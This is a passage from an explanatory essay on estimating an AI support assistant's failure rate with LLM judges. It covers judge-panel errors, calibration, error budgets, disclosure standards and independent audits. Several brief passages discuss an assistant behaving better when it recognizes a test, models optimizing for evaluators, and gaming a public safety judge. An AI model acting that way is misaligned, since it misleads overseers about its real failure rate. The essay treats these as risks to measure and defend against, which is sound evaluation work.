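A low correlation isn't reassuring either, because a panel can look more independent as it becomes less accurate. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs where a group of judges with a strong position bias already favored the answer marked as worse. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the share of correct verdicts among the pairs with the strongest agreement fell to 79%.

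Replacing some of the language models with another kind of model may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. It tested only two decision models and couldn't identify the cause.

### A risk score without labels

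Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, ask a more modest question: which of a panel's verdicts most need a human check? Their score, SCUR, requires no labels. A statistical model first estimates how strongly the panel as a whole prefers one answer to the other, and how each judge departs from that preference. Three warning signs follow from it:

- The panel's estimated preference is close to even.
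- A judge's stated confidence is low, or doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- The preference changes when the evaluator swaps the order of the answers or rewords the rubric.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile z, from 0 to 1, by comparing the item with a reference set. It then combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to produce a high risk score. On one item from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the verdict was so sensitive to the changes in presentation that the risk score was 0.97.

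Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks with known answers. In the table, the last two columns give the chance that a wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a correct one, where 0.5 is guesswork:

| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Error rate in the safest half | SCUR | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 0.732 | 0.728 |
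| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 0.632 | 0.603 |

SCUR had the best average score in every setting, usually by a small margin. Its lead was clearer in a harder test that compared only items with identical votes, where it scored 0.693 against 0.621 for the best alternative. SCUR therefore captures some information that vote counts miss.

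But all three signs measure departures from the panel's own consensus. The three judges with a shared blind spot would confidently accept a polite leak of customer data, in either order and under any rubric, and SCUR would give it a low risk score. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't guarantee correctness when judges share systematic errors. When the panel's average confidence was at least 80%, the score performed close to chance on LLMBar (0.539). SCUR also ranks items against one another, so half of them would still rank as safest even if the panel were wrong about all of them. The support assistant's company could use SCUR to decide which conversations its experts should read first, but not to estimate the assistant's failure rate.

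### Anchors outside the panel

To find an error that all the judges share, an evaluator needs evidence that doesn't come from judges of the same kind. There are several sources, and each leaves something untested:

| Anchor | Example | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks built with known answers | A refund request to which the written policy gives one answer | Requests that nobody knows how to construct |
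| Planted errors | A good transcript with one refund amount altered | Kinds of error that the planters didn't think of |
| Formal or physical checks | A program confirms that the payment ledger shows the refund | Whether the customer was owed it |
| Later outcomes | The customer disputes the charge within 60 days | Failures that customers never notice |

In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen advises developers to check whether the task was accomplished wherever possible. For example, someone who doesn't understand the code of a greatest-common-divisor function can still run it on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. Huyen adds that the result of a whole task can be easier to check than a single step, just as it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge a particular move.

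Evaluators can use planted errors to measure reviewers as well as judges. Suppose staff plant 50 errors in a set of technical reports, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 24 that nobody planted. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reports contained about 30 real errors (24 / 0.8) and the reviewers missed six. If the reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, there were 60 and they missed 36. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, and the second becomes more likely as the work gets harder, because people can plant only errors they understand.

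All four anchors weaken when a system's outputs exceed its reviewers' expertise. An evaluator can multiply two large primes and ask the system to recover them, and so know an answer they couldn't have found by factoring the product, but few valuable tasks can be built from a known answer. Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Later outcomes may take years to show whether a research plan succeeded, and a good plan can fail through bad luck.

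Errors take longer to notice when the output is fluent. Huyen points out that a reviewer can easily reject a gibberish summary of a book, but may have to read the book to check a fluent one. An AI judge can do the checking instead, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that these judges grade against their own answers, so they tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

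An evaluator can test an oversight method on cases that specialists are able to mark. General staff mark the same cases with any AI assistance they will have in practice, and the evaluator uses the specialists' labels to measure how often the staff are wrong. Researchers call this sandwiching because the staff know less than the specialists, and the system's knowledge is somewhere between the two or comparable to theirs. Applying the result to cases that nobody can mark is an extrapolation.

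### Each check needs a check

Anchors can be faulty too. A ledger can contain mistakes, proof-checking software can have bugs, and a panel of specialists can share a misconception. If every check needs another check, none of them may be conclusive.

In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, the sociologist Harry Collins called a version of this problem the experimenter's regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminum bars in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detector worked, physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which they could learn only from a working detector. Collins argued that experiments alone could not resolve this circularity, and that the community closed the debate partly on other grounds, such as judgments about which experimenters were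 competent.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had good evidence, partly because they had calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. The pulses were a form of planted error. Weber's side objected that real waves might not resemble them, and one might object to other planted errors in the same way. In 2010 a small group of physicists took the idea further by secretly adding a false signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it, analyzed it and drafted a paper before learning that it was false. The exercise tested the instruments, the software and the people together, but only for a kind of signal that theory already predicted.

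Collins's argument is strongest when the only evidence that an instrument works is that it gives the expected result. A company is in that position if it trusts its judge because the judge rates the assistant as good, as the company expected. The argument is weaker when a check relies on something whose errors are better understood and have a different source, as with the ledger.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines a harder case, in which nobody had a trustworthy standard. To show that mercury expands evenly with temperature, one would need another way to measure temperature, and any other thermometer would need the same proof. Mercury and alcohol thermometers, both marked to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, did in fact differ by about six degrees in the middle of the scale.

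In Chang's account, people began with the sensations of hot and cold, which were good enough to show that some instruments rose and fell with temperature. They then found events that seemed to happen at a constant temperature, such as the boiling of water, and refined these when they turned out to vary. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other, a minimal requirement since a body can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed even when they contained air at different densities, so Regnault preferred them. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each standard is good enough to build a better one, which then corrects it.

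This does answer the regress, because it shows that measurement can improve without a true scale at the start. But Regnault's requirement only tests consistency, and the three judges with a shared blind spot would easily pass it. Thermometry also had instruments that worked on different physical principles, and a theory that linked temperature to pressure, heat and work. Language models learn from overlapping text, and no comparable theory predicts how often a helpful answer should be harmful.

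Metrology, the science of measurement, makes the regress finite through traceability. A factory's gauge is compared with a reference gauge, the reference with a national standard, and the national standard with the definition of the unit, which is set by agreement. Each comparison adds a stated uncertainty. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. The cylinder's mass was therefore exactly one kilogram by definition, but laboratories could still check its stability by comparing it with its official copies, which drifted from it by around 50 millionths of a gram over a century. The present definition fixes the value of a constant of nature, so laboratories can realize the kilogram by different methods and compare the results.

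An AI evaluator can build the lower part of such a chain by comparing the judge with trained staff and the staff with specialists. Suppose the judge catches 85% of the failures that staff identify, and staff identify 90% of those that specialists confirm. Of 1,000 failures confirmed by specialists, the judge catches 765 of the 900 that staff found, plus between 0 and 100 of the rest. Its sensitivity by the specialists' standard is therefore between 76.5% and 86.5%. Measuring the judge directly against the specialists would narrow this range, but reporting the range is still better than reporting 85% without saying whose labels were used.

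The end of the chain depends on the requirement. For "the refund reached the customer's account", the chain ends in bank records, which are about as reliable a reference as a factory has. For "the assistant handled the complaint fairly", it ends in the company's written definition and the people who apply it. This is legitimate, since the kilogram also began as a convention, but people and guidelines change more than the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram. The company would have to have new specialists regularly label the same set of conversations to find out how far its standard had drifted.

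When no specialist can assess the work, evaluators have no more trusted judge to check their judges against. Unless some part of the work can be run, proved or followed up, they can only compare the judges with each other. The resulting figure is the rate at which a named panel disapproves of the work. Calling it a failure rate would require evidence that the panel can recognize failures in work of that kind.

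## Deciding whether the figure supports the decision

The support assistant's company has an estimate of 1.2%, an interval from 0 to 3.6% and a limit of 2.5%. It can't launch on that evidence because the interval extends above the limit, but it could spend money improving almost any part of the measurement. An error budget helps it choose which part to improve by listing each source of error and how far it could move the result. The budget also separates spread, which is the variation between repeated measurements, from bias, which would push every repetition in the same direction.

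An uncertainty budget can be very short. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) tests models on 37 reasoning questions. A model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the small sample of questions added a standard error of 0.15, for a combined 0.17 (the square root of 0.08² + 0.15²). The comparison group of only five people added more uncertainty. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the paper's more cautious claim is 95% confidence that it is at the 86th percentile or higher.

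The support assistant's budget is longer:

| Source of error | Kind | Plausible size | Effect on the 1.2% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test conversations | Spread | From the formula | ±0.5 |
| 300 acceptable calibration conversations | Spread | From the formula | ±2.3 |
| 200 calibration failures | Spread | From the formula | ±0.1 |
| Wrong expert labels on flagged conversations | Bias | Three labels, in either direction | −1.2 to +1.2 |
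| Judge stricter or more lenient than during calibration | Bias | False-alarm rate of 2% to 4% | −1.2 to +1.2 |
| Mix of requests differs from real service | Bias | Billing disputes are 10% to 30% of requests, not 20% | −0.35 to +0.35 |
| Refunds confirmed but never recorded | Bias | No mismatch in 1,000 ledger checks | 0 to +0.3 |
| Assistant behaves better when it recognizes a test | Bias | Fails up to twice as often when a conversation looks real | 0 to +0.5 |

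The sizes of the biases are assumptions, but the company could check each one. The row on billing disputes assumes that the assistant fails in 4% of disputes and 0.5% of other requests, and the last row assumes that 60% of the conversations look like tests. Random changes in the judge's verdicts don't need their own row because the first three rows already include them.

The three spread terms combine to ±2.4 points, nearly all of it from one row. The biases don't combine in the same way, because they may not cancel. If all five were at their upper ends, the true rate would be about 4.8%. That is unlikely, but the company has no probabilities for the biases, so it can't combine them into one interval. It should report the ±2.4-point interval and list the biases next to it.

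A small pilot with several judges and prompts can estimate how much each source of variation adds to the spread in scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls this approach total evaluation error, after a similar framework for surveys. On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance, while differences in average score between prompt wordings accounted for under 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would reduce the standard error by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

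Messing also found that ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, while his wider intervals contained it at least 95% of the time. However, the target was the average verdict of the same panel of judges, which may be wrong.

### When the experts are wrong

Suppose a specialist rereads the nine supposed false alarms and decides that three were real failures. The judge then has 6 false alarms among 297 acceptable conversations (2.0%) and catches 173 of 203 failures (85.2%), so

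true rate = (0.040 − 0.020) / (0.852 − 0.020) = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Three changed labels have doubled the estimate. Each one adds about 0.4 percentage points, or 40 failures in the batch of 10,000. A fourth would raise the estimate to 2.8%, above the limit.

Rereading only those nine could only raise the estimate. If three of the 170 flagged failures were acceptable, the estimate would fall to nearly zero. The specialist should therefore reread all 179 flagged conversations, blind, as in any label audit. Errors among the 321 unflagged conversations matter much less, because three wrong labels there would move the estimate by about 0.02 points.

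### When to stop refining

The company can stop refining a component when no plausible error in it would change the decision. To apply this rule, it works out how wrong each value would have to be to bring the estimate up to 2.5%:

| Component | Value used | Value that gives 2.5% | Plausible range | Keep refining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 4.0% | 5.05% | 3.6% to 4.4% | No |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 43% | 79% to 89% | No |
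| False-alarm rate | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% to 5.6% | Yes |
| Billing disputes' share of requests | 20% | 57% | 10% to 30% | No |

The company has to apply the rule again after each improvement. With 3,000 acceptable calibration conversations, the upper end of the interval would be only about 0.4 points below the limit, so the possible 0.5 points from test recognition, which hardly mattered before, could change the decision. Several small errors could also change it together, even if none could alone. The company should write down the plausible ranges before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to call any inconvenient error implausible.

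### Choices after an inconclusive result

The company has several ways forward. The middle column counts new expert labels, and the last assumes that the true failure rate is 1.2%:

| Choice | New labels | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| More calibration labels | 2,700 | An interval of about 0.3% to 2.1% |
| A better judge | None | An upper limit of about 2.2%, if the judge flags only 1.5% of conversations |
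| Direct human review | About 710 | An 88% chance of showing that the batch is below the limit |
| A narrower claim | None | A borderline result for requests other than billing disputes |
| No decision | None | No new evidence |

More calibration labels are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Collecting them makes most sense if the company will use the same judge many times, and even then it needs some fresh labels for each new version of the assistant.

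Fiedler points out that an evaluator can switch to a better judge without collecting new human labels, by running the new judge on the existing calibration set. Suppose the new judge also catches 170 of the 200 failures but flags only 1.5% of the 10,000 conversations. Even if every flag were correct and the judge's sensitivity were only 79%, the failure rate would be 1.9% (1.5 / 0.79), or about 2.2% with an allowance for sampling. The company wouldn't need to know the false-alarm rate for this calculation. However, such a judge is hard to find, and if the company tries many, it needs separate labels to measure the one it chooses.

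For a single launch, direct review is the best choice if no better judge is available. Experts would read the 400 flagged conversations and confirm about 104 failures. The batch's failure rate could then reach 2.5% only if the judge had missed at least 146 failures among the 9,600 conversations it accepted, or 1.5% of them. Finding no more than one failure in a random sample of about 310 accepted conversations would rule that out with 95% confidence. If the judge's sensitivity is 85%, the sample would meet this condition 88% of the time. A somewhat larger sample would allow for the chance that the batch was unusually easy. With direct review, the decision depends almost entirely on the experts' judgments. If a third of the flagged conversations they cleared were really failures, the true rate would again be about 2.4%.

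Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when a judge's measured error rates are poor, instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favorable answer. The company could keep having people handle billing disputes and launch the assistant for everything else. Under the budget's assumptions, the judge would flag about 3.4% of the other conversations, which is almost exactly the highest rate that passes the threshold test. The company should base the restriction on what it already knew about the risks, because if it tries many groups of customers and launches for whichever looks best, some groups will pass by luck.

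Waiting is sensible when a failure could do serious harm and better evidence is a few weeks away. But the current service stays in place during the wait, and if it fails in 5% of conversations, customers will keep experiencing those failures.

### What an outsider needs to recompute the result

An outsider can recompute the 1.2% and its interval from six counts: 10,000 conversations tested, 400 flagged, and the four cells of the calibration table (170, 30, 9 and 291). Percentages alone aren't enough, because the interval depends on the counts. The company also has to explain how it chose the calibration conversations, since a sample that favors suspicious cases has to be weighted.

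*LLJ Cards* covers the wider context with 45 questions on five cards. The questions cover the judge's version and access date, the full prompt, how the final score is computed, what the evaluation criteria miss, when the team stopped improving the judge and how often the team will retest it. None of them covers the four counts, so a company could answer all 45, reporting 92% agreement with experts as evidence of validity, without giving readers enough information to correct the failure rate.

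In a checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to report both of the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, the size of the calibration set, whether several systems share it, and which kinds of randomness the reported intervals cover. Messing's reanalysis of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard shows why the last item matters. The published intervals cover only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

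Anand surveyed how much researchers disclose. Five searches, fixed in advance, found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320 of these, and 227 turned out to compare systems with a model judge. Among the 227:

| Disclosure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
| States the number of test items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Identifies the judge's version | 38.8% |
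| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order of answers | 15.9% |

A language model did the coding, so these figures have measurement errors of their own. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers disagreed with it only once about repeat runs. They agreed less about whether a paper identified the judge's version (a kappa of 0.45), so that figure is much less reliable. The 19.8% may be too high, because it includes papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order of the answers. The survey's table has no line for the judge's error rates, so it doesn't show how many of the results readers could have corrected.

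Full disclosure can damage a test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they could mislead a user, with 196 remedies. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies the severity of each problem by its likelihood, which starts at 1. Unlimited runs by developers, for instance, have a severity of 0.8, and restricting those runs cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24. On longevity, which is how well a benchmark resists developers training or tuning their models to it, AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 and a private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, mostly because academics publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

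AILuminate keeps its judge private because a developer who had it could block every response it would flag and get a perfect safety score, while the failures that the judge misses would still reach users. But a secret judge is harder for outsiders to check. Publishing the six counts avoids most of this conflict, because the counts reveal neither the test items nor the judge's prompt. Auditors can examine the rest in confidence.

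BenchRisk's scores are rough. Experts estimated the severities and likelihoods, and the project accepts benchmark makers' statements about their own practices without proof. When five of the researchers independently assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. AILuminate, which came first overall, also shares at least one author with BenchRisk.

### Changes that require a new check

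A result applies only to the judge, assistant and users that the company measured. Different changes call for different amounts of new work:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Minimum recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Both of the judge's error rates | Run the new judge on the labeled conversations |
| Reworded rubric, same definition of failure | Both error rates | The same |
| New definition of failure | The expert labels as well | Relabel, then measure the judge again |
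| New version of the assistant | The failure rate and both error rates | Test again and label a sample of the new outputs |
| New user population | The mix of requests, and possibly both error rates | Sample from the new population and label some of it |

After any of the first three changes, the company can rerun the judge on the stored test conversations, but it shouldn't combine the old flagged rate with the new error rates. It should keep rerunning the judge on a few labeled conversations in case the provider updates it without notice. The company can decide on these steps in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices includes a similar Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will validate them.

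### Whether outside evaluators solve the problem

So far, the company has been measuring its own product. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the problem extends to the whole industry. The measurements meant to verify AI systems are produced under the same competitive pressures as the systems themselves. Developers learn what evaluators look for and optimize for it, and models may do the same without being instructed to. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

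Research on measurement error can also involve financial ties. Messing discloses that MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid his salary for the work, that he holds shares in several AI-related companies, and that he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. These ties give readers a reason to want someone else to repeat his calculations, though they don't make the calculations wrong.

Gasser and colleagues propose periodic independent reviews of whether each metric still tracks what it was meant to measure, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses that invalidate a benchmark unless someone revalidates it. They overstate their case when they claim that a model's performance adapts immediately while evaluators are testing it. A model can respond to signs of a test within a conversation, but lasting adaptation normally requires further training. Their argument is strongest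 for fixed, public tests, because a company can train its assistant on a known set of questions much more easily than it can prepare for a random sample of next month's customers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) takes a similar middle position, that benchmark scores are still useful but need additional auditing.

An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch has less reason to stop checking once the answer is favorable, but it will probably repeat the developer's mistakes if it uses the same judge and rubric. In the essay's example, the Hubble telescope's mirror was off by about two microns, and the instruments used to verify it were miscalibrated. A second team using the same instruments would have approved the mirror again, so NASA needed an instrument that worked differently. Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for payment or future access,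 and developers can learn to optimize for a respected outside test as they do for any other.

Independent evaluation is therefore a good reply to the problem of incentives, but only a partial one to the problem of shared instruments. How much it adds depends on access. To check the 1.2%, outsiders would need:

- the full log of test conversations and verdicts, from which they draw their own random sample, including conversations that the judge accepted
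- the judge, its prompt and its rubric, so that they can run it on errors they have planted
- the experts' labels and instructions, and specialists of their own to relabel a sample
- the same version of the assistant that customers will use, with its tools and memory
- records from real service after launch, including how many conversations took place as well as how many customers complained
- the right to publish an unfavorable result.

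To protect customers' privacy, the evaluators may have to work inside the company's systems. They can still be independent as long as they choose the sample. If the company selects the 500 conversations they review, they can check the labels and the arithmetic, but they can't tell how often the assistant fails.
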